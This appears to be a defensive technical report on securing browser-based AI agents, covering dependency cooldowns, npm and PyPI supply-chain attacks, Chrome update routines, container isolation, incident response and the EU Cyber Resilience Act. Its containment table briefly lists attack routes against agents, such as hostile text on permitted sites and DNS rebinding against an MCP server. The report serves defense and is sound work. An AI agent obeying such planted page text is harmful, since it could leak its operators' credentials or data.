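npm exempts only the packages a team names from its cooldown, not their dependencies. A team that exempts `playwright` to get a release early must also exempt `playwright-core`, because each Playwright release needs the matching version. With uv, the cause of a failure is harder to find because Astral deliberately leaves the cooldown out of the error messages. A version that is too new therefore seems not to exist.

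A bot's cooldown doesn't cover packages that a developer installs by hand, and Renovate leaves transitive packages to the package manager. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* therefore recommends setting a delay in both the bot and the package manager. It also says that Renovate can read a container image's release time only from Docker Hub and, by default, indefinitely holds back updates that have no release time. Playwright's official image is in Microsoft's registry, so a team that applies one cooldown to everything might never get a pull request for a newer image.

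A cooldown on the framework package also delays updates to the bundled browser, because a new browser build comes only with a new framework release, although none of these settings covers the browser directly.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by April 2026. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The popularity of seven days may reflect the tools teams use more than the attacks they face. Warnings from security linters, programs that check configuration files, prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt notes that one such linter, zizmor, has a seven-day default. One repository's cooldown had no effect because its configuration used `default: 4` instead of `default-days: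 4`.

### How soon malicious releases come to light

The case for cooldowns is that registries usually remove a hijacked release of a popular package within hours. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other npm packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that these versions were available for about two hours. It also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. Nesbitt reports that William Woodruff, who popularized the idea in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had windows of opportunity of less than a week.

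*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, so a longer one could have stopped at most five more.

These studies start from attacks that somebody found and reported, so they probably leave out the ones that stayed hidden longest. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, too long for any practical cooldown to have helped. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a new detection system found 219 malicious PyPI packages that neither OSV nor Snyk had listed. Those packages were downloaded 39,420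 times in three months, an average of about 180 each.

Popularity probably explains much of the difference. Many companies examine a new release of Axios, but hardly anyone looks at a package with 180 downloads. A cooldown therefore protects a team well against a hijack of a popular package but poorly against a decoy or a small add-on. The software around browser agents includes many small add-ons.

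### The case against waiting

A cooldown also delays security fixes. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose 24-hour rule held up an urgent fix until the team added an exemption. Similarly, if npm's cooldown blocks a patched version, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning and exits with an error code.

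Bots propose security updates without waiting for the cooldown to end, but a later step can still block them. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot tells pnpm to ignore its cooldown while preparing a security update. Santos-Grueiro writes that recent pnpm versions with an explicitly set cooldown check the lockfile again at installation and abort if a version is too new. A build that tests Dependabot's proposal could therefore reject the fix until it is old enough, unless the team exempts that version.

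The exception also depends on someone having labeled the release as a security fix. Microsoft fixed the DNS rebinding flaw in Playwright's MCP server months before any advisory appeared, and until then an update bot had no sign that version 0.0.40 was urgent. A Playwright release may also bring hundreds of Chrome fixes, but the advisories for those flaws are listed under Chrome, not `playwright`, so Dependabot would treat the release as routine and wait three days.

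Malicious code can also lie dormant until the cooldown is over. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The SANDWORM_MODE packages, for example, delayed their more thorough search for two to four days on ordinary machines. A scanner may still find harmful code during the cooldown if it is in the package from the start, but there may be little to find if the package downloads the code later.

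In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues against waiting to update, because people who wait rely on others to install the release, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to notice. He would rather have the registries hold every release in a queue before distributing it, as Debian does for two to ten days before a package reaches its "testing" version. A queue would also protect a developer who runs `pip install` outside a project, where the project's settings don't apply. This seems a better design than thousands of separate configurations, but an agent team can't introduce it on npm or PyPI.

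Other critics doubt how much waiting achieves. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) accepts the claim that cooldowns are easy, but not that they are free or very effective. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* accepts that they buy time but says that they "cannot create trust". Sonatype sells an alternative, a firewall that quarantines suspicious packages. Even Willison (2026), who calls cooldowns probably the best current defense, says they rely on the hope that someone else will spot the attack.

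### Do victims or scanners raise the alarm?

Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies find most hijacked releases through automated analysis, so cooldowns don't depend on other users being compromised first. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* credits companies such as Socket and Snyk with detecting compromised packages early.

Some of the evidence that automated checks catch malicious releases is strong. Socket flagged the malicious `jscrambler` release within minutes, and Desimone's release comparison caught the compromised Axios release. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, so more than half of its alerts were correct. One person could check a day's alerts in a morning.

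Other evidence is less reassuring. When Desimone reported the compromised Axios package, Elastic's security team was already dealing with an alert from a machine that had installed it, so victims and scanners raised the alarm at about the same time. In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool, nobody alerted npm for more than four hours. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, npm then removed the packages within an hour, but the attackers had already stolen secrets from thousands of developers. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that tools such as its own GuardDog detect malware only if someone has written a rule for the signs it shows. The 219 packages missing from OSV and Snyk show how much malware can go undetected.

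The reply is convincing for popular packages. Scanners check new releases whether or not anybody installs them, so a cooldown should keep most of its value even if many more teams adopt one. Paterson himself notes that scanners are getting good and that a delay gives them more time. The objection and the reply both matter less for obscure packages, which have few victims and which few scanners examine closely. A team is better off reading a small add-on's code before installing it, or doing without it.

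### When an update breaks the agent

A release with no malicious code can also stop an agent from working. Playwright 1.64.1 fixed the redirect bug with Chromium 155 and later, which affected requests that first require a permission check with another site. Any interception rule could trigger it, even one for an unrelated address. According to Releasebot, 1.64.1 also fixed a bug that sometimes caused desktop apps controlled by Playwright to lose their first window.

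Playwright 1.65 changed behavior on purpose. Each of the following changes makes sense, but each could disrupt an agent that worked the day before:

- **Cookies.** When a program asks which cookies belong to an address, Playwright now follows the web standard more closely. It no longer returns a cookie set only for `example.com` when the program asks about `shop.example.com`. An agent program that checks for a login cookie this way could wrongly conclude that it had been logged out.
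- **Proxy credentials.** Playwright now sends the username and password for a proxy server only to the proxy. A program that had also used them to log in to a website has to supply them separately.
- **Page snapshots.** Snapshots no longer include some text that the browser doesn't display, such as text directly inside a collapsed section. The model may miss an answer that it used to find there, and no error will show why.

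The proxy change also improves security, since earlier versions could apparently send the proxy password to a website that asked for a login. The release notes list it as a breaking change, so nothing would prompt an update bot to fast-track it.

Playwright's version numbers don't indicate such changes. Under a common convention, only a change in the first number means existing programs may break, and Dependabot can set different delays depending on which number changed. But Playwright has made breaking changes while raising only the second number. Tanaka and colleagues review research that found breaking changes even in the smallest kind of release among Java packages.

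Waiting a week would have avoided several faulty Playwright releases. Three of the four feature releases from June to October 2026 received a corrected version, after eight, six and seven days. One correction, 1.62.1, restored clickable images that had been missing from the snapshots models read. A three-day cooldown would have ended before any of the three corrections came out, so a team that wants to update sooner needs its own tests.

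### What three days gain and cost

If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package and it stays available for eight hours, as Cline's did, a team that updates once a day without a cooldown has a one in three chance (8 ÷ 24) of installing it, assuming its update time is unrelated to releases. A team that updates weekly has a chance of about 5%, and one whose agents fetch the newest version several times an hour is almost certain to get it. A three-day cooldown reduces the chance to zero, because the malicious version is gone 64 hours before the cooldown ends.

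Now add the same three days to the wait for a browser fix.

| Where the three-day delay applies | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package, available for eight hours | 33% chance of installing it | 0% |
| Browser fix that comes with Playwright | 19 days on average | 22 days |
| Browser fix directly from Google, checked daily | Half a day on average | 3.5 days |

Delaying updates by three more days adds about a sixth to the already long wait of a team that gets its browser through Playwright, but it makes the wait seven times as long for a team that takes Google's builds directly. Google fixed eight exploited zero-days in Chrome by early December 2026, so the second team would have spent up to 24 extra days on a browser with a flaw that attackers were known to use. It would have gained little, because none of the poisonings described earlier involved a browser build from Google.

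A Playwright release is a harder case, because the delay that guards against a hijacked package also holds back a browser. Let *p* be the chance that someone hijacks Playwright's package in a given year. Let *h* be the chance, on any one day, that a page breaks into the agent through a flaw that the next release would have fixed. Assume nine releases a year, an eight-hour hijack, daily updates and equal damage from either kind of break-in. Then:

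- Taking releases at once costs *p* ÷ 3 break-ins a year.
- Waiting three days costs 9 × 3 × *h* = 27*h* break-ins a year.
- Waiting is better if *p* is greater than 81*h*.

If *p* is 1%, waiting is better only while *h* is below about one in 8,100. Nobody has measured either number, and neither event is known to have happened. Even so, an agent that works with a few internal sites has an *h* close to zero and can wait. A fleet that opens thousands of untrusted pages a day with the sandbox off has a much higher *h* and should not wait. If the browser comes separately from Google, delaying Playwright updates no longer delays browser updates, so waiting adds almost no risk from an outdated browser.

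### A rule for each component

The calculation supports different delays for different parts of a deployment:

| Component | When to take an update |
|---|---|
| Chrome or Chrome for Testing, directly from Google | The same day, after a brief check that the agent still works |
| Framework, if the browser comes separately | After three days and the team's own tests |
| Framework, if it brings the browser | As soon as the tests pass, within a few days at most |
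| Other packages | After three to seven days, but at once for a security fix that affects the agent |
| MCP server | On the framework's schedule, from a fixed version and never `@latest` |
| Linux libraries | As soon as the distribution publishes a security update |

The Linux libraries need no cooldown because, as Nesbitt explains, an author's release already goes through a distribution's people and build process before it reaches users. A delay would hold back fixes that someone has already reviewed.

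For other packages, the evidence for having a cooldown is much stronger than the evidence for any particular length. Most of the benefit comes in the first day. Waiting three days allows for a weekend or a slow response, and waiting seven does little harm if the agent can't reach the package's flaws.

If a team skips the waiting period for a security fix, the exemption should cover only the fixed version. pnpm lets a team exempt a single version, such as `nx@21.6.5`. npm only allows exemptions by package name, which would also let through a later hijacked release, so the team should remove the exemption once the fix is installed. A team should base an exemption on an entry in a vulnerability database, since an attacker can easily write "urgent security fix" in a release note.

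The optional trust policy in pnpm can also block a genuine fix, because it rejects a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tested the policy on the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of one security fix to `semver` that its maintainers had published by hand. A cooldown exemption doesn't lift that block, so the team has to exempt the version from the trust policy too.

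The rule works less well when a new browser needs a new framework release. Google scheduled Chrome 155 for October 6, 2026, and Playwright released its fix for the redirect bug in version 1.64.1 on October 14. A team that installed Chrome 155 immediately and then waited three days to install 1.64.1 could have had failing requests until October 17. Playwright 1.64.0 would not have helped, because its Chromium 156 had the same problem. Going back to the browser from Playwright 1.63 would probably have restored the requests, but that browser lacked the critical fixes Google published in early October.

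In such a case, the browser update is urgent enough that the team should not wait out the framework's cooldown. The team can quickly compare a small patch release that repairs a known fault with the previous version, exempt only that release from the cooldown, and install it the same day. If the agent can do without interception for a week, the team could turn it off instead, but not if interception keeps the agent away from blocked sites.

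A fixed cooldown on Playwright updates is hard to justify for an agent that uses Playwright's Firefox or WebKit on the open web. The team can't get a fix from Mozilla or Apple until Playwright ships it, so every Playwright release is also a browser update.

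## What update and scanning routine works in production?

Two or three engineers can keep a browser agent up to date if the build system does the repetitive work and people only approve changes and handle failures. The routine below assumes the team builds its own container image, controls Chrome through Playwright or Puppeteer, and runs its agents in worker processes that each start a browser, carry out tasks and exit. One engineer is on call for urgent updates, and a second reviews every change.

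### Preparing the build

The team sets up five things once:

1. The build saves an SBOM with every image and adds the exact browser build to it, because scanners may miss the browser. It gets the number by asking the browser program for its version. After an incident, the team can search the saved SBOMs for a bad version, even one that is no longer in the lockfile.
2. The build installs packages strictly from the lockfile, so a version published an hour earlier can't slip in. In Node.js, `npm ci` does this and stops with an error if the lockfile doesn't match the project's manifest. For Python, pip can require a recorded hash for every package.
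3. Install scripts stay off, except for packages that the team names, because several of the 2026 attacks ran through them.
4. The browser arrives in a separate step. The build downloads one named version of Chrome for Testing and compares its SHA-256 hash with the one in the team's repository.
5. The build file names the base image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, because a publisher can move a tag to a different image.

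npm 12 makes the third step easier. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), the list of permitted packages goes into `package.json`, where a reviewer will see any addition. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives the commands. `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` shows which scripts npm would block, and `npm deny-scripts` blocks a package for good.

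The new version also refuses dependencies from web addresses and Git repositories unless the team allows them. The PhantomRaven campaign hid its malware behind web addresses. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in February that a Git dependency could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program, and so run code even with install scripts switched off. pnpm has blocked dependency scripts since January 2025, according to dates Robert checked in the npm registry. The build should also pin the package manager's version, since an old one may lack these protections.

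For the fourth step, a Playwright project runs the browser installation after `npm ci`. Playwright also publishes packages such as `@playwright/browser-chromium`, which download a browser while npm installs them, but does not recommend them. A Puppeteer project can use `puppeteer-core`. To get the first hash, an engineer can download the archive over two different networks and compare the results. That would reveal tampering on one connection but not on Google's server. Afterwards the build can use the team's stored copy, and it stops if the contents change.

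*Running in Docker*, a page in the documentation of the web-crawling library Crawlee, recommends image tags that fix the versions of both Node.js and the automation library, with the same library version in `package.json`. Pinning the image by digest is stricter, but it also freezes the Linux libraries, so an update bot should propose a new digest every week. The Linux distribution also needs updating. Playwright dropped support for Debian 11 in version 1.62 and Ubuntu 20.04 in 1.63, so a team with an old base image may be unable to install the next browser release.

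### Scanning, testing and releasing

The build scans each change, and a separate job rescans the deployed image every day because advisories also appear for software that hasn't changed. The alert for the DNS rebinding flaw in Playwright's MCP server came months after the fix. In a project with no changes that week, only a scheduled scan would have found the flaw. Neither job needs publishing tokens or production keys.

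The team rebuilds the image every week, to match Google's weekly security updates, and immediately after an urgent Chrome notice. Those notices appear in a busy feed. On November 6, 2026, the 12 newest posts on Google's Chrome Releases blog covered only four days, and just one announced a general stable update for desktop computers. A script can select the posts labeled both "Desktop Update" and "Stable updates" and open an urgent ticket if a notice lists a critical flaw or mentions an exploit in the wild. The exploit check is needed because Google rated one of the year's exploited flaws only medium.

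Before release, the build tests the new image on recorded agent tasks. Playwright can save a site's responses in a HAR file, a standard record of a browser's network traffic, and serve them again later. The team records a few dozen successful tasks along with the model's tool calls, then replays those calls in the new browser without the model. The same calls should end on the same page. Since version 1.63, Playwright's traces can also store the page snapshot at every action, so the build can compare what a model would read before and after the update. The comparison would reveal a missing button, which produces no error. HAR files can contain cookies and login tokens, so the team should record them with test accounts.

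A replay may not expose network bugs, such as the redirect failures of October 2026, because the responses come from a file. The build therefore also runs a few live tasks on sites that the team controls. Mason and Ravichandran recommend testing with Chrome's beta version, and a weekly run gives the team time to find such problems before an urgent fix forces it to upgrade.

The new image first gets a small share of new tasks, perhaps 5%. Agents fail often enough anyway that a fault in the image can go unnoticed at this stage. Vardanyan's agent, for example, completed about 85% of the challenges in a benchmark of web games. An agent with a 15% failure rate fails 15 of 100 tasks on average, and by chance it fails 23 or more only about 2% of the time. An alarm at 23 failures would catch a release that raised the failure rate to 25% about seven times in ten, but it would usually miss a rise to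 18%. The recorded tasks are therefore needed to catch subtler faults.

The team keeps the previous image so it can roll back within minutes. Rolling back also restores the old browser and its security flaws, so the build should let the team change the framework and the browser separately. A browser rollback should expire after about a day so a temporary fix doesn't stay in place for months.

Deploying a new image does not update browsers that are already running, so each worker logs its browser's version at launch. A central setting specifies the oldest permitted build, and the comparison must use the full build number, not just the major version. A worker with an older browser finishes its current task and exits, and the system stops every worker after four hours regardless. For longer tasks, Playwright can save cookies and site storage and load them into a new browser, but the saved file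 is as sensitive as a password.

### A critical fix on a Tuesday

Google released Chrome 149.0.7827.155 with 33 security fixes on a date Mondoo (2026) gives as June 16, 2026. FreeBSD's copy of Google's notice lists seven critical flaws, six of them use-after-free bugs. Playwright 1.61 had come out the day before with the earlier build 149.0.7827.55.

That build was missing two earlier updates from the same branch. According to TechRadar's *Update Chrome now*, Google had fixed an exploited V8 flaw, CVE-2026-11645, in 149.0.7827.103. It had fixed 27 more flaws in 149.0.7827.114. Playwright's next feature release came on July 24, so a team that waited for it would have used the old browser for at least 38 more days.

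The table shows how a team with the routine above could have handled the notice. The times are invented, based on the notice appearing at 14:00 and a build with its tests taking an hour. In the right-hand column, the framework's developers publish a release with the fixed browser the next morning. Puppeteer's developers sometimes update the browser through a new framework release. Puppeteer's *Supported browsers* lists four releases from early 2025, 24.2.0 to 24.3.1, each with a newer build of Chrome 133.

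| Time | No matching framework release | Matching release on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The script sees the notice and opens an urgent ticket | The same |
| 14:30 | The on-call engineer enters build 149.0.7827.155 and its hash, and leaves Playwright at 1.61 | The on-call engineer finds no release yet and limits agents to approved sites |
| 15:30 | The tests pass, and the second engineer reviews the change | |
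| 16:00 | The new image gets 5% of new tasks | |
| 18:00 | The new image gets all new tasks, and the on-call engineer raises the oldest permitted build | |
| 22:00 | The last old worker reaches its four-hour limit and stops | |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The on-call engineer checks the logs for old builds and closes the ticket | The release appears; the on-call engineer compares it with the previous one and exempts it from the cooldown |
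| 12:00 | | The tests pass, the second engineer approves, and the new image gets 5% of new tasks |
| 14:00 | | The new image gets all new tasks, and the on-call engineer raises the oldest permitted build |
| 18:00 | | The last old worker stops |

The last old browser stops after eight hours if the team replaces the browser directly and after 28 hours if the team waits for the framework update. Direct replacement carried little risk in June because Playwright's developers had also tested 1.61 with stable Chrome 149. It is riskier when the fix comes with a new major version of Chrome. If the tests fail, the team can limit its agents to approved sites, as in the right-hand column, until it finds the cause. The team can't replace the browser directly if the agent uses Playwright's own Firefox or WebKit builds.

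When the next framework release arrives, the team checks that its bundled browser includes every fix in the current one. Otherwise the update could remove fixes the team has already installed.

### Containment outside the browser

Updates don't help against a flaw that has no fix or a poisoned release that nobody has noticed. In those cases, the team can limit what an attacker gains by breaking in.

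A good arrangement puts the browser and the agent program in separate containers. The browser loads untrusted pages but has no API keys. The agent program can reach only its own browser, the model provider and the services its tasks require. The browser can reach the public web but not the company's internal network or the internal address where cloud machines get temporary credentials. Each task gets a new pair of containers, which the system deletes afterwards. If the agent uses valuable accounts, a virtual machine for each task is safer, because it doesn't share the host's kernel.

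Network limits stop malware in the agent program's container from sending stolen data straight to an unknown server, and they make theft easier to detect. The malware might still send data out through a permitted service, or by having the browser open a URL that contains the data.

The containers should hold no credentials that outlast the task. A small proxy outside them can add the model provider's key to each request, so the key never enters the containers. The agent can use separate website accounts with limited permissions and log out at the end of the task, which on many sites makes a copied session cookie useless. Mudryi and colleagues describe a Browser Use feature that replaces passwords with placeholders in the text sent to the model and restores the real values just before an action. This hides passwords from the model provider but doesn't protect them from a malicious package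 or a browser exploit, because the agent program and the browser still handle the real values.

When the agent program and browser run in separate containers, the agent program needs a network connection to control the browser, and no other program should be able to use that connection. On a single machine, a local pipe is safer. Since version 1.59, Playwright programs can share a running browser with other programs, through a named pipe unless the developer chooses a host and port.

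These layers would have limited the documented cases in different ways:

| Documented case | What would have limited it | What the attacker might still have done |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's credential stealer | The network limit would have blocked `models.litellm.cloud`, and expiring keys would have lost their value | Used keys during the task |
| Axios and `jscrambler` | With install scripts off, the malware would not have started | Put the code in the library itself |
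| `indexed-btree` | The network limit would have blocked Slack and Telegram | Waited for a program that may use Slack |
| SeleniumGreed | A closed control port would have kept strangers out | Attacked from inside the network |
| DNS rebinding against Playwright's MCP server | With the server in another container, a page in the agent's browser would not have found it on `localhost` | Attacked a developer's own computer |
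| Browser Use's faulty domain check | A list of permitted destinations in the network would have stopped the browser | Put hostile text on a permitted site |
| Chrome zero-days of 2026 | A virtual machine for each task would have confined the attacker to one task's data | Used the sessions open at that moment |

### After installing a poisoned package

The team should assume that the package's code has already run, and work through these steps:

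1. **Isolate.** Disconnect the affected workers, build machines and laptops from the network, but keep copies of their disks. Someone will need them to find out what the malware took.
2. **Find the other copies.** Search the saved SBOMs and build logs for the bad version. This should include container images built while the version was available, since removing a package from the registry doesn't remove it from them.
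3. **Replace credentials.** From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the affected machines could read, then issue new ones. Start with those that can publish packages, change code or manage cloud accounts. Sign the agent's accounts out of all sessions, since a new password doesn't always cancel a stolen cookie.
4. **Rebuild.** Reinstall the machines, and build new images from a lockfile and base image that predate the bad release. Empty the package and build caches first. The attack route that researchers had found at Cline went through a poisoned build cache. Check Git hooks and the MCP settings of coding assistants too, because SANDWORM_MODE changed both.
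5. **Check what the team publishes.** Look for releases, branches or workflows that nobody on the team created, since several of the 2026 attacks spread from one victim's projects to the next.

Speed matters most in the third step. TeamPCP used LiteLLM's stolen credentials five days after poisoning Trivy's GitHub Action. Desimone blames the spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and `telnyx` on victims who did not replace their credentials quickly enough. Stolen npm tokens that skip two-factor login should do less damage from about January 2027, when GitHub plans to stop such tokens from publishing directly and let them only prepare releases for a person to approve.

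The team should also warn others. Desimone at first handled the Axios compromise like an ordinary vulnerability, which researchers usually disclose only privately until a fix exists. He then concluded that malware already spreading to other people's machines calls for an immediate public warning, and posted everything he knew.

### In-house or hosted browsers

A team that runs its own browsers decides when to update, but it also takes on work that has little to do with its agent. Browserless sells an alternative to self-hosting, so it has a reason to stress this burden, but the problems it lists are real. Docker gives a container only 64 MB of shared memory by default, which makes Chromium pages crash under load. Finished browser processes pile up unless something cleans them up. Every Playwright upgrade requires rebuilding the image.

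A hosted service takes over this work. In return, the provider handles the pages and login sessions of every task, and customers can't install an urgent fix themselves. Before signing, a team should ask:

- Which exact browser build is running now, and where does the provider publish it?
- How many hours after a critical Chrome notice do new sessions get the fix, and when does the provider end old ones?
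- Is the browser sandbox on, and does each customer's session have its own virtual machine?
- Does the service use a fork of Puppeteer or Playwright, and how far is it behind the original?
- What happens to cookies, recordings and downloaded files when a session ends?
- How soon does the provider tell customers about a break-in?

Some providers publish part of this. The browser-testing service Sauce Labs lists each browser version with a date in its *Quarterly Browser Testing Updates*. On ChromiumOS, it supports only the two newest Chromium releases. Under such a rule, Director's browser would have been retired long before it fell 16 versions behind.

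A hosted browser suits a small team with nobody on call at night, provided the provider's answers are good. In-house browsers make more sense for agents that work on internal sites or use accounts the company would not entrust to a provider. A team that runs its own browsers needs at least two people who can run an urgent update.

### Official guidance and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

For operators, the most specific official advice is Playwright's warning about untrusted sites and Google's recommendation of the two-week Chrome version. Neither is binding.

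The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it is aimed at manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning connected hardware and software supplied in the EU. A team that only uses an agent is usually not covered. The Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, is too broad in saying that "all entities" must now report.

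The table applies the scope rules to browser agents. The rules come from a European Commission FAQ and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July 27 guidance.

| Situation | Covered by the Act? |
|---|---|
| A company builds an agent for its own use | No |
| A company offers an agent that runs entirely on its own servers | Usually not |
| A company sells a desktop app or browser extension containing an agent to EU users | Yes |
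| That app depends on servers that the same company designed | Yes, the servers count as part of the product |
| A volunteer publishes a free open-source agent and earns nothing from it | No |

A company that builds Playwright into a product it sells is responsible for that product, including for choosing its components carefully. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects national authorities to follow it.

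According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. They submit reports through a single EU platform. These duties also cover products already on sale.

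*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw et al., 2026) explains that an incident counts as severe if, for example, it leads to the introduction or execution of malicious code. A company that shipped a desktop agent containing one of the malicious Axios versions would therefore probably have to report it now, and would also have to tell affected users what they can do.

The reporting duty is less clear for Chrome zero-days. The Commission's FAQ says that a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in its product even if the flaw comes from another company's component, unless attackers can't use it in that product. The FAQ also quotes a narrower recital (explanatory paragraph) from the Act, which describes cases where the manufacturer establishes that an attacker caused a security breach by using a flaw in the manufacturer's own product. On that reading, a company whose app includes Chromium must report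 a zero-day only once it has reliable evidence of an attack through its own app, not each time Google announces one. The company still has good reason to ship the fix, and from December 2027 the Act will require security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years.

Small companies have the same reporting duties, but the recitals of the European Union regulation say that authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. The 24 hours start when the company becomes aware, which according to the FAQ can happen through a customer, a researcher's published report or its own monitoring. The on-call engineer should therefore write down when the first reliable evidence arrived.
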